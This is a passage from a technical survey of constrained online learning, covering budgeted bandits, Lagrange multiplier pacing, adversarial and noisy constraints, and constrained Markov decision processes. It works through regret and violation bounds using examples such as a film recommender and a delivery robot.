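| 2 | 0.09 | Thriller | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | Thriller | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.27 | Thriller | 0.36 |
| 5–11 | 0.36, falling to 0.30 | Cartoon | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.29 | Thriller | 0.38 |
| 13–21 | 0.38, falling to 0.30 | Cartoon | 0.29 |

From evening 12 onwards, the agent shows the thriller on exactly one evening in ten. No fixed penalty would produce this result. The varying penalty stays around 0.3, the difference between the two ratings.

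As long as $y$ stays above zero after the start, $y/\eta$ equals the signed violation so far. Here $y$ never exceeds 0.38, so the agent is never more than 3.8 thrillers over its allowance. Positive violation is much larger. Each thriller exceeds that evening's limit by 0.9, so if violation is measured on the agent's actual choices, the positive sum grows in proportion to $T$ even though the total stays on target.

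Because the price starts low, the agent shows 13 thrillers in 100 evenings, which exceeds a strict budget of ten. In the knapsack model, play would stop on evening 72, at the eleventh thriller. A common remedy is to aim for slightly less than the full budget.

Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents a version for many resources, LagrangeBwK, as a game between two learning algorithms. One picks an arm $a$ and the other picks a resource $i$. After rescaling so that every budget equals $B$, the payoff is

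$$r_t(a)+1-\frac{T}{B}\,c_{t,i}(a).$$

The first algorithm tries to make this large and the second tries to make it small. The second therefore puts more weight on whatever resource the first is overusing, which has the same effect as raising that resource's price. With $K$ arms and $d$ resources, regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\frac{T}{B}\sqrt{TK\ln(dT/\delta)}.$$

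The comparator is the best policy that knows every arm's distribution in advance. If OPT is that policy's expected total reward, the best possible rate is

$$\sqrt{K\cdot\mathrm{OPT}}+\mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{K/B},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove this with a matching lower bound. Take a million rounds, ten arms, a budget of 100,000 and a best policy that earns 0.63 per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, LagrangeBwK's bound is about 32,000 and the best possible one is about 8,800.

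The term $\mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{K/B}$ means the agent may lose a share $\sqrt{K/B}$ of the achievable reward. Exploration uses up the budget, so a small budget limits learning however many rounds there are. With ten arms and a budget of ten, that share is 1, so the bound does not guarantee any reward.

One algorithm that reaches the best rate assumes the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost for each arm, then plays the arm with the best ratio of reward to priced cost. Such optimism about cost would risk breaking a per-round limit, but it is acceptable under a total budget because an arm that costs more than expected only leaves less for later rounds.

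Advertising is a common application. In the textbook's model, the agent bids in one auction per round, sees whether it won and what it paid, and tries to win as many items as its budget allows. The multiplier rises when the agent spends faster than $B/T$ per round, which makes expensive wins less attractive, and falls when it spends more slowly. Advertisers call this pacing. For the related problem of choosing which of one advertiser's pay-per-click ads to show, Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt B$, up to logarithmic factors. Both results are about models, and neither source reports data from a working ad platform.

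### Why changing costs are harder

So far each arm's rewards and costs have come from fixed distributions. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that if rewards and costs can change arbitrarily, no agent can always keep its average cost within the limit and also earn as much reward as the best fixed mix of arms that, in hindsight, would have stayed within that limit.

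The proof uses a small game. Each day the agent chooses to be bold or cautious, and an adversary makes the day calm or rough. The average cost must not exceed 0.

| | Calm day | Rough day |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

If at most half of the days are rough, an agent can be bold every day, stay within the limit and earn 1 per day. If every day is rough, it can be bold only half the time, and it earns 0 on average. The adversary exploits this difference:

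1. Make days rough until the agent's share of bold choices so far is three-quarters or less.
2. Then make days calm until half of all days have been calm, and return to step 1.

If the agent's share of bold days never drops to three-quarters, the rough days continue forever and its average cost stays above 0.5. To respect the limit, the agent must therefore at some point have been cautious on at least a quarter of the days so far. The adversary then switches to calm days until half of all days have been rough. An agent that was always bold would by then have met the limit and earned 1 per day. The days before the switch make up at least half of the total, so this agent was bold on at most seven-eighths of all days and earned at most 7/8 on average. The adversary repeats the cycle, so the average shortfall does not shrink to zero over time.

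The agent's caution would have been necessary if the rough days had continued, and it could not predict that they would stop. Mannor and colleagues also work out the most that any agent can guarantee. In this game, it is $1-q$ when a share $q$ of the days are rough. With half the days rough, that is 0.5, against the comparator's 1.

### Weaker goals that agents can reach

Most later work weakens the comparator by requiring it to satisfy the constraint in *every* round. In the game above, a fixed mix can then be bold at most half the time, because its expected cost must stay at or below 0 even on rough days. If half the days are rough, this comparator earns 0.25 per day. An agent with no regret against it could still earn only a quarter of what always being bold would have earned. *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the impossibility proof to continuous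 actions and then adopts this comparator.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a comparator that must meet the budget over windows of $K$ rounds. Setting $K = 1$ gives the weak comparator, and $K = T$ gives the one that Mannor and colleagues ruled out.

Another option is to keep the strong comparator but promise only a fraction of its reward. Measure costs so that the limit is 0 and all costs lie between −1 and 1, and suppose some fixed mix of actions stays at least $\rho$ below the limit in every round. The largest such $\rho$ is the Slater margin. An agent that follows the comparator with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the safe mix otherwise has an expected cost of at most

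$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot1-\frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot\rho=0$$

in every round. If rewards are never negative, it earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the comparator's reward. As Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, explain, this is the fraction that the best earlier algorithms guarantee, up to sublinear regret. It is never more than a half, and for $\rho=0.1$ it is one-eleventh.

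Guarantees are weaker still under a strict budget, because the agent can't overspend now and make up for it later. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives an example with a budget of $T/2$ and one useful arm, which uses one unit of budget per play. The arm earns 0.5 per play in the first half of the run, and in the second half it earns either 1 on every play or nothing. An agent that spends 80% of its budget in the first half gets four-fifths of the best fixed mix's reward in both cases, and any other split does worse in one of them. In the worst case, the ratio between the best fixed mix's reward and the agent's grows with $\log T$.

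Stradi and colleagues instead limit how much the constraints change. They measure this change by $C$, the sum over all rounds of the distance between the mean costs and a fixed reference. If the agent sees every arm's cost after each round, both regret and positive violation are of order $\sqrt T+C$, and the agent doesn't need to know $C$. Rewards may vary arbitrarily.

If the agent sees only the chosen arm's cost, it has to spend about $T^{\beta}$ rounds on random exploration, where the designer sets $\beta$. Regret is then of order $T^{\beta}+C\,T^{1-\beta}$, and positive violation is of order $T^{\max\{1/2,\beta\}}+C$. Over a million rounds with $C=100$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the choice looks like this:

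| What the agent sees | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|
| Every arm's cost | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Chosen arm's cost, $\beta=1/2$ | 101,000 | 1,100 |
| Chosen arm's cost, $\beta=2/3$ | 20,000 | 10,100 |

More exploration lowers regret here, but the agent breaks the constraint more often while exploring. A designer who doesn't know roughly how large $C$ is can't tell which setting is better.

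### How low violation can go

The most active research area is constrained online convex optimisation. In each round, the agent picks a point, such as a dose or a power level, from a convex set, then observes a convex loss function and a convex constraint function. The comparator is usually a fixed action that satisfies every round's constraint.

Constraints are easier to handle when they never change. *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (2026) traces how researchers reduced cumulative violation of fixed constraints from order $T^{3/4}$ in 2012 to a constant, while regret stayed at order $\sqrt T$.

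For constraints that change arbitrarily, Sinha and Vaze achieved regret of order $\sqrt T$ and positive violation of order $\sqrt T\log T$ in 2024. Sarkar and Sinha explain and extend the method in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025). The agent keeps a running total $Q$ of positive violation. It takes a gradient step on the loss plus $\lambda e^{\lambda Q}$ times the positive part of the constraint, where $\lambda$ is small. Unlike the multiplier on the family account, $Q$ never falls after a cautious round.

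Suitably scaled, the analysis comes down to one inequality:

$$\text{regret}+\tfrac12\left(e^{\lambda Q}-1\right)\le\sqrt t+\tfrac12 .$$

Since $e^{\lambda Q} - 1$ is at least 0, regret is at most about $\sqrt t$. Breaking constraints can make regret negative, but no lower than $-t/2$. So $e^{\lambda Q}$ can't exceed roughly $4t$, and $Q$ is at most $\ln(4t)/\lambda$. This bound is logarithmic because the penalty for violations grows exponentially, while the reward from them grows only linearly.

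Sinha and Vaze had to choose a fixed $\lambda$ based on the length of the run. Sarkar and Sinha shrink it over time at a rate close to $1/\sqrt t$, so their bounds hold at every round $t$. But the constants are so large that their printed bound on violation falls below the maximum possible violation only after about four million rounds.

A different algorithm takes a gradient step on the loss and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies all constraints revealed so far. The permitted region can only shrink, and a violation occurs only when a new constraint excludes the agent's current position. In two dimensions, each such cut removes a substantial amount of the region's area or perimeter, both of which are finite. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier*, used this to bound positive violation by order $T^{1/3}$.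 They conjectured that the violation is in fact bounded by a constant.

Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) later refuted their own conjecture. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* constructs a case in $d$ dimensions where the algorithm's violation grows at least like $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$, which is $T^{1/4}$ in two dimensions. Ignoring constants, the algorithm's worst-case violation over a million rounds in two dimensions is therefore between about 32 and 100. In high dimensions the lower bound approaches $\sqrt T$, which is also the best upper bound for this algorithm. Another algorithm might do better, because the known lower bound on violation for *all* algorithms doesn't grow with $T$.

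### Doing without slack

Many multiplier methods need a Slater margin, which means that some action stays below the limit by at least a fixed amount $\rho$. A large multiplier then pushes the agent towards that action, which brings the multiplier back down. When the constraints come from a fixed distribution, the classic bound on total violation over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T/\rho$. With a margin of 0.01, that allows a violation of about 100,000 over a million rounds.

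Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, remove the need for a margin by subtracting a small, carefully chosen amount from the multiplier's running balance each round. The balance then does not grow too large, even if no action is strictly below the limit. Expected regret is of order $\sqrt T$ against a comparator that only has to satisfy the constraint on average, and expected signed violation is of order $\sqrt T\log T$. For arbitrary constraints, a modified version bounds positive violation at the same rate, but the comparator must then satisfy every round's constraint.

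### Noisy readings

The methods above for arbitrary constraints assume exact readings. Aggarwal's proof that noise makes it impossible to control both regret and positive violation uses two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In both, the agent picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and earns $x$. In the first, the limit on $x$ is always 0.5, but each reading of the excess is off by 0.3, up or down at random. In the second, the readings are exact, but the limit switches at random between 0.2 and 0.8.

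In the first situation, the agent loses reward if it stays below 0.5, and in the second, every choice above 0.2 breaks the limit at least half the time. Whatever the agent does, either its expected regret in the first or its expected positive violation in the second is at least $0.1\,T$. Knowing the noise distribution helps little, since the larger of these two quantities still grows almost in proportion to $T$ when the noise is Gaussian.

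Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, therefore limits the net overspend over every run of consecutive rounds. It keeps a running balance of observed overspend, resets the balance to zero whenever it turns negative, and gives the constraint a weight that grows exponentially with the balance. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ and its largest overspend is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. No algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ can remove the logarithmic factor from the overspend.

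Bollini and colleagues still keep both regret and positive violation to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, with noisy costs. The results are compatible because Bollini and colleagues assume that costs come from fixed distributions, and they measure violation by the *mean* cost. By that standard, choosing 0.5 is acceptable in both of Aggarwal's situations, where the average limit is 0.5.

### What the agent has to see

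The table sets out what each result requires the agent to observe, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Constraint | Result | What the agent observes | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict budget, fixed distributions | Badanidiyuru and colleagues | Chosen arm's reward and costs | $\sqrt T$ if the budget grows with $T$ | At most one round's cost |
| Fixed distributions | Bollini and colleagues | Chosen arm's reward and costs | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, positive |
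| Total change $C$ | Stradi and colleagues | All arms' rewards and costs | $\sqrt T+C$ | $\sqrt T+C$, positive |
| Total change $C$ | Stradi and colleagues | Chosen arm's reward and costs | $\sqrt T+C\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T+C$, positive |
| Arbitrary, convex | Sarkar and Sinha | Exact value and slope of the constraint, slope of the loss | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, positive |
| Arbitrary, convex, two dimensions | Balasundaram and colleagues | Slope of the loss, whole constraint | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{1/3}$, positive |
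| Arbitrary, convex, noisy | Aggarwal | Noisy versions of the value and slopes | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, largest net overspend |

On the family account, a point in a convex set would be a list of probabilities, one for each film, and the slopes at that point would reveal the rating and cost of every film, including those the agent didn't show. A recommender doesn't get this information, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that the convex methods have no immediate way to handle separate arms when the agent sees only the results of its own choice. The recommender would have to use the methods in the rows that need only the chosen arm's results.

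### Which rules suit a total

A cap of five notifications a week works well as a budget. Sending one extra on Monday does little harm if the agent sends one fewer on Friday, and every notification uses exactly one unit, so the agent can count them and stop at five. The multiplier helps the agent decide which notifications are worth sending, so that it doesn't use up the week's allowance by Tuesday.

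A limit on a total is a poor fit for a rule such as "never recommend this film to a child". The rule can be encoded by giving each forbidden recommendation a cost of 1, giving everything else a cost of 0, and setting the limit to 0. No round can then have a cost below the limit, so cautious rounds can't cancel bad ones, and signed and positive violation are the same. But a bound of order $\sqrt T$ still allows about 1,000 forbidden recommendations in a million rounds, before constants. The Slater margin is zero, so the guaranteed fraction of the best reward is also zero. A strict budget of zero would end play at the first mistake, after the child had seen the recommendation. A service that can recognise the film should mask it instead.

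## Constraints on agents whose actions have later effects

A budget of ten thrillers treats every evening alike, because showing one thriller doesn't change what the next one costs. Many agents have no such luck. A delivery robot that takes a short cut through a busy yard may have to come back the same way. The standard model for these problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. If $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ are policy $\pi$'s expected total reward and cost over an episode of $H$ steps, the task is

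$$\max_{\pi}\;V_r(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad V_c(\pi)\le\tau .$$

In the simplest case, the robot makes one delivery per episode. The shortcut has a reward of 1, because the parcel arrives early, and a cost of 1, because the robot drives among pedestrians. The road around the yard has a reward and a cost of 0. The expected cost may be at most 0.3, so the best policy takes the shortcut 30% of the time and earns 0.3.

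### Writing a policy as visit frequencies

Without a constraint, an agent that knows the process can find its best policy by working backwards. It picks the best action for each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. As Efroni and colleagues explain, this can fail when total cost is limited, because whether an action is worth its cost in one state depends on how much of the allowance the policy uses in the others.

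The way round this is to describe a policy by its visit frequencies, which the literature calls occupancy measures. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward and cost are then plain weighted sums:

$$V_r=\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a),\qquad V_c=\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a).$$

The frequencies can't be negative, and those for the first step must match the starting state. After that, the agent must leave each state exactly as often as it arrives there:

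$$\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

The objective and the constraints are linear in $q$, so finding the best policy is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total frequency of state $s$ at step $h$ gives the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in that state.

Suppose the gate locks behind the robot half the time, so that it has to return through the yard, which adds another unit of cost. If the robot takes the short cut with frequency $x$, then by the flow condition it makes a forced return with frequency $x/2$. The expected cost is $1.5x$, so the robot can take the short cut only 20% of the time. The version without the gate is enough for the rest of the argument.

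### The right value but not the right policy

A fixed weight has an all-or-nothing effect here, as it did with the thriller and the Pac-Man orchestrator. At a penalty of $y$ per unit of cost, the short cut scores $1-y$, so the robot always takes it if $y$ is below 1 and never takes it if $y$ is above 1. If $y$ is exactly 1, all policies score the same, so no fixed penalty singles out 30%.

Oddly, the penalty does reveal how much reward the best policy earns. For each $y$, take the highest score that any policy can reach if it pays only for cost above the limit and gets a credit for staying below it:

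$$D(y)=\max_\pi\big\{V_r(\pi)-y\,(V_c(\pi)-0.3)\big\}=\max\{1-y,\,0\}+0.3\,y .$$

This starts at 1, falls to 0.3 at $y=1$ and then rises again. Its minimum equals the most the robot can earn within the limit, so the difference between the two, called the duality gap, is zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit.

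The best achievable reward is a concave function of the cost limit, which is the property that duality theory requires. Expected totals can depend on a policy's action probabilities in complicated ways, so the proof uses visit frequencies instead. For example, averaging the visit frequencies of the best policies for limits of 0.2 and 0.4 gives another valid set of frequencies, so some policy produces it. That policy has a cost of at most 0.3 and earns the average of the two rewards, so the best reward at a limit of 0.3 is at least that average.

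Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks that can closely imitate any policy. If the network's action probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, its visit frequencies are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$ that is $100\,\epsilon$, so an agent that looks far ahead needs a very accurate network. The gap can also reappear if the constraint must hold for a range of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap vanishes only when the range shrinks to a single value.

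Even when the duality gap is zero, finding the right multiplier and then solving an ordinary problem with that penalty doesn't work in general. Two years later, the same four researchers explained why in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place, $R_0$. From $R_0$ it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to $R_0$. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss at every step solves the problem exactly.

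No weights lead to that policy. Suppose a step in $R_0$ earns 1 and a step in the regions earns $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in $R_0$, which is too much. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent moves to that region and never leaves. If both weights are 1, which are the correct multipliers, all policies earn the same, so the weights don't determine what the agent should do.

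This difficulty is common because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic, whatever the weights in the reward. If the best constrained policy has to randomise, some deterministic policy must therefore earn the same weighted reward, and an algorithm that maximises that reward may return the wrong one.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to adjust the multipliers after training. They add the multipliers to the state and train a single policy to respond optimally to any value of them. During deployment, the agent raises a region's multiplier when it has visited that region too little and lowers it when it has visited more than required, so the multiplier keeps a record of the shortfall. They prove that the long-run average meets every requirement with probability one, and that the reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible,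 where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ bounds how far a single reward can be from its required average. In a simulation where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

The usual approach, which trains the policy and multiplier at the same time, also achieves the right average but reacts slowly. In the three-place problem, a multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy took about 8,000 more rounds to switch because it had to relearn its response. The shortfall kept growing in the meantime.

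The agent can also keep a running constraint total in its state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two methods that do this. The earlier one, by Sootla and colleagues, sets the reward to minus infinity once the constraint allowance runs out, aiming for compliance in every run. The newer one keeps the penalty bounded, which makes it possible to prove bounds on regret and constraint violation.

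### Breaches that cancel out

A robot with an adjustable penalty always takes the short cut while the penalty is below 1 and never takes it while the penalty is above 1. Suppose it takes the short cut in three of ten episodes and follows the safe policy in the other seven. The signed violation is $3\times0.7-7\times0.3=0$, and the positive violation is $3\times0.7=2.1$. Over a thousand episodes in the same proportion, the signed violation is still 0, but the positive violation is 210. A robot that takes the short cut with probability 0.3 in every episode has a violation of 0 on both measures.

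If each episode is a single delivery, pedestrians would hardly notice the difference, since both robots cross the yard on about three deliveries in ten and only the expected cost of each episode's policy differs. The difference matters when episodes are long. If an episode is a day of 100 deliveries and the limit applies to the day's average cost, the switching robot crosses the yard 100 times on three days out of ten, while the randomising robot crosses about 30 times every day and seldom more than 40.

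The switching also matters when training ends and the owner wants to keep one policy. The robot's latest policy is either "always" or "never", and neither is right. Standard theorems for multiplier methods avoid this problem by giving guarantees for a mixture, which picks one of the policies from training at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the policy that runs may break it badly. They demonstrate the switching on a two-armed bandit. The owner needs last-iterate convergence, a guarantee that the final policy is itself close to the best one within the limit.

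### Linear programmes against multipliers

Efroni and colleagues compared the two main approaches for an agent that must learn the process as it acts. In their linear-programming methods, the agent estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities after every episode and puts confidence intervals around them. It then solves a linear programme for the best policy under the most favourable values in those intervals. Because the agent assumes the lowest plausible costs, it never rules out the truly best policy, but the policy it picks may exceed the true cost limit.

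With high probability, positive violation and lost reward over $T$ episodes are each at most of order $\sqrt T$, even if episodes that earned more than the best permitted policy don't offset losses in others. The violation bound holds because each policy meets the limit in the agent's optimistic model, so its true excess can't be larger than the model's error. These errors shrink as the agent collects data, and their sum grows like $\sqrt T$.

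Their multiplier methods add the constraint cost, weighted by a multiplier, to the loss the agent minimises. In each episode the agent then solves an ordinary Markov decision process or improves its policy for one, which takes much less computation than solving either of the two linear programmes. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, the smaller programme has about a million variables and the larger about a billion, and the agent has to solve one every episode. But the multiplier tracks only the running total of excess cost, and the researchers could bound only signed violation. They suspected that this weakness came from the optimisation method rather than their proof, and left open whether multiplier methods could do better.

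### A penalty that curves

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer. They replaced the flat price with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty. If the robot takes the short cut with probability $x$, it now maximises

$$x-\frac{1}{2\eta}\Big(\max\{0,\;y+\eta\,(x-0.3)\}\Big)^2 .$$

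Under a flat price, each increase in $x$ costs the same, so the robot goes to one extreme or the other. Under the squared penalty each increase costs more than the last, and a single value is best:

$$x=0.3+\frac{1-y}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta=10$ and a starting multiplier of 0, the robot takes the short cut 40% of the time in the first episode. This exceeds the 30% limit by 0.1, so the multiplier rises by $10\times0.1$ to 1, and from the next episode onwards the robot takes the short cut exactly 30% of the time.

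A learning agent has to work with estimates, and its positive violation and lost reward both grow like $\sqrt T$. These bounds require the agent to know a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and at least roughly by how much. The agent repeats this policy until its model is good enough to begin exploring. The squared penalty doesn't split into separate rewards for each step, so the agent has to solve a series of ordinary problems in each episode. Müller and colleagues call their method provably safe during exploration, but that claim is too strong because the bound on violation keeps growing.

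### Margins that shrink

Later methods do not need a known safe policy. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) compares these methods and adds a new one, FlexDOME. The table gives the bounds over $T$ episodes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Lost reward | Positive violation | Violation at a million episodes | Guarantee for the final policy | Known safe policy needed |
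|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme, 2020 | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | No | No |
| Multipliers, 2020 | $\sqrt T$, signed | No bound | – | No | No |
| Squared penalty, 2023 | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, 2024 | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$ | 380,000 | Yes | No |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | $T^{6/7}$ | $T^{6/7}$ | 139,000 | Yes | No |
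| Policy optimisation, 2025 | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | No | No |
| FlexDOME, 2026 | $T^{5/6}$ | Nearly constant | Depends on the problem | Yes | No |

Two groups, led by Stradi and by Zhu, developed the policy-optimisation methods of 2025. They settled the question that Efroni and colleagues had left open, but their convergence results cover only averaged policies. The two methods from 2024 cover the final policy, but with very weak bounds.

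FlexDOME starts from the 2024 methods' idea of stopping the swings by adding two regularisation terms with a small weight $\kappa$. One rewards the policy for its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, so the robot changes its behaviour gradually as the price moves instead of jumping from always taking an action to never taking it. The other pulls the price towards zero, which damps its swings. Together they give the process a single resting point.

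Unfortunately, that point is slightly off. For the robot it satisfies

$$x=0.3+\kappa\,y,$$

so with $\kappa=0.1$ it settles at about 40% instead of 30%. Lowering $\kappa$ to 0.01 brings this down to 31% but leaves less damping. The new ingredient in FlexDOME is a safety margin $m$, which makes the agent aim for a limit of $0.3-m$. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $m=0.11$, the robot settles just under 30%.

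Both $\kappa$ and $m$ shrink over time, roughly like $t^{-1/6}$ in episode $t$. The violation in that episode is then at most

$$\max\{0,\;\text{learning error}_t+\text{regularisation error}_t-m_t\}.$$

Zuo and colleagues choose a margin that shrinks no faster than either error, so violations stop once the margin covers both errors. Earlier methods with margins only ensured that the total margin offset the total error, which is enough for signed violation but not for positive violation. The margin also lowers reward by an amount that shrinks like $t^{-1/6}$, which adds up to order $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ episodes. For a million episodes, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

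A nearly constant bound on violations can still be large. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode of an early phase, and the length of that phase grows at least as fast as $H^9$, which is already about two million with five steps per episode. The agent also needs a lower bound on the Slater margin $\rho$ to cap its multipliers, though it doesn't need to be given the policy that achieves that margin.

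In simulations with 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME kept violations close to zero, while a plain multiplier method and the method of Kitamura and colleagues kept accumulating them. FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than Kitamura and colleagues' method. Without regularisation, the swings returned. The experiments used $10^{-5}$ times the theoretical margin to speed up learning, so they support the mechanism more than the theorem.

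The guarantee for FlexDOME's final policy needs different settings, fixed in advance for a target accuracy $\epsilon$. Zuo and colleagues state that after about $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes the policy earns within order $\epsilon$ of the best permitted reward and doesn't violate the limit at all. That figure looks optimistic, because if the error shrinks like $t^{-1/6}$, as in their main theorem, reaching $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) also get $\epsilon^{-6}$ for a closely related method, down from the $\epsilon^{-14}$ they derive from the 2024 analysis.

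Lu and colleagues report lower exponents, but they count computing steps rather than episodes of experience. Their method needs about $(1/\epsilon)^{3.5}$ policy updates if it makes one between changes to the Lagrange multiplier. Each extra update between changes brings the exponent closer to 2.

### How many episodes it takes

If all that matters is the policy at the end, the question becomes how much experience the agent needs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer it for two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may lose up to $\epsilon$ in reward and exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may still lose $\epsilon$ in reward but mustn't exceed the limit. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out logarithms, the required numbers of episodes are

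$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2},\qquad\qquad\text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

With 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a Slater margin of 0.5, the relaxed standard takes 1.25 million episodes and the strict one 125 million, ignoring constant factors. The relaxed figure matches the known lower bound for problems with no constraint, so a constraint that tolerates small violations makes learning essentially no harder.

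The strict standard requires more episodes because the agent has to aim below the limit. Liu and colleagues use a gap of $\rho\epsilon/(2H)$, which is small enough to keep the lost reward within $\epsilon$. The agent must then estimate costs about $H/\rho$ times more precisely, and the number of episodes grows with the square of the precision. In the example, this multiplies the number of episodes by about $(5/0.5)^2=100$. No algorithm can avoid this increase in general, because a matching lower bound holds even for agents that can try any action in any state at any time.

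The strict standard applies to the policy that the algorithm returns, not to its behaviour during training. The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies used during training. A mixture that picks "always take the short cut" three times in ten and "never" the rest of the time would meet the strict standard, even though three of every ten policies drawn would break the limit. The algorithm also needs heavy computation. Even under the relaxed standard, the theorem requires on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^4$ updates to the Lagrange multiplier per episode, or about six million in the example.

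### When there are too many states to count

All these bounds on episodes grow with the number of states, which makes them too large to be useful for most real tasks. A robot that describes its surroundings with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states. With five actions, five steps per episode and $\epsilon=0.1$, even the relaxed bound exceeds 60 billion episodes. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same state twice.

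The methods behind the bounds keep a separate estimate for every state and action, so the robot cannot use what it learns at one corner of the yard when it reaches another. The lower bound also grows with the number of states $S$, so an algorithm can do better only by assuming that states share some structure.

Tran and colleagues make such an assumption. In their main case, rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in a fixed number of known features, so the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. They also extend the method to more general function classes, where a measure of the class's complexity replaces the feature count. In both versions, the guarantee applies to the final policy, and the agent can explore an unknown environment.

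The bound is still far too large to be practical. In the linear case it grows with $H^{16}$ and $\epsilon^{-6}$. For ten features, five steps, one constraint, $\rho=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is about $10^{22}$ episodes, ignoring constant factors. This is far more than the 60 billion episodes for a million separate states, although the guarantee for that smaller figure covers only a mixture of policies.

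Some agents, such as robots that run continuously, are never reset between episodes. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies linear problems of this kind in which the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. It shows that lost reward and constraint violation both grow no faster than order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, improving on the best earlier bound of $T^{3/4}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound from about 32,000 to 10,000.

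Tran and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial problem whose best policy they could compute exactly. Over 15,000 policy updates, the regularised version swung much less than the unregularised one. They leave continuous actions and neural networks to future work, so their theorems don't yet cover the kind of policy a robot with a camera would normally use.

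## What it costs to satisfy the constraint in every episode

The methods described so far for constrained Markov decision processes let the agent break the limit while it learns. Even FlexDOME stops violating the limit only after an early phase that can be very long. An agent that starts with one known safe policy can, with high probability, stay within the limit from its first episode. This reduces the agent's reward, and regret bounds capture only part of that loss.

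### Where the reward goes

Suppose the delivery robot makes one delivery per episode and its expected cost may be at most 0.2. It has four routes.

| Route | Reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
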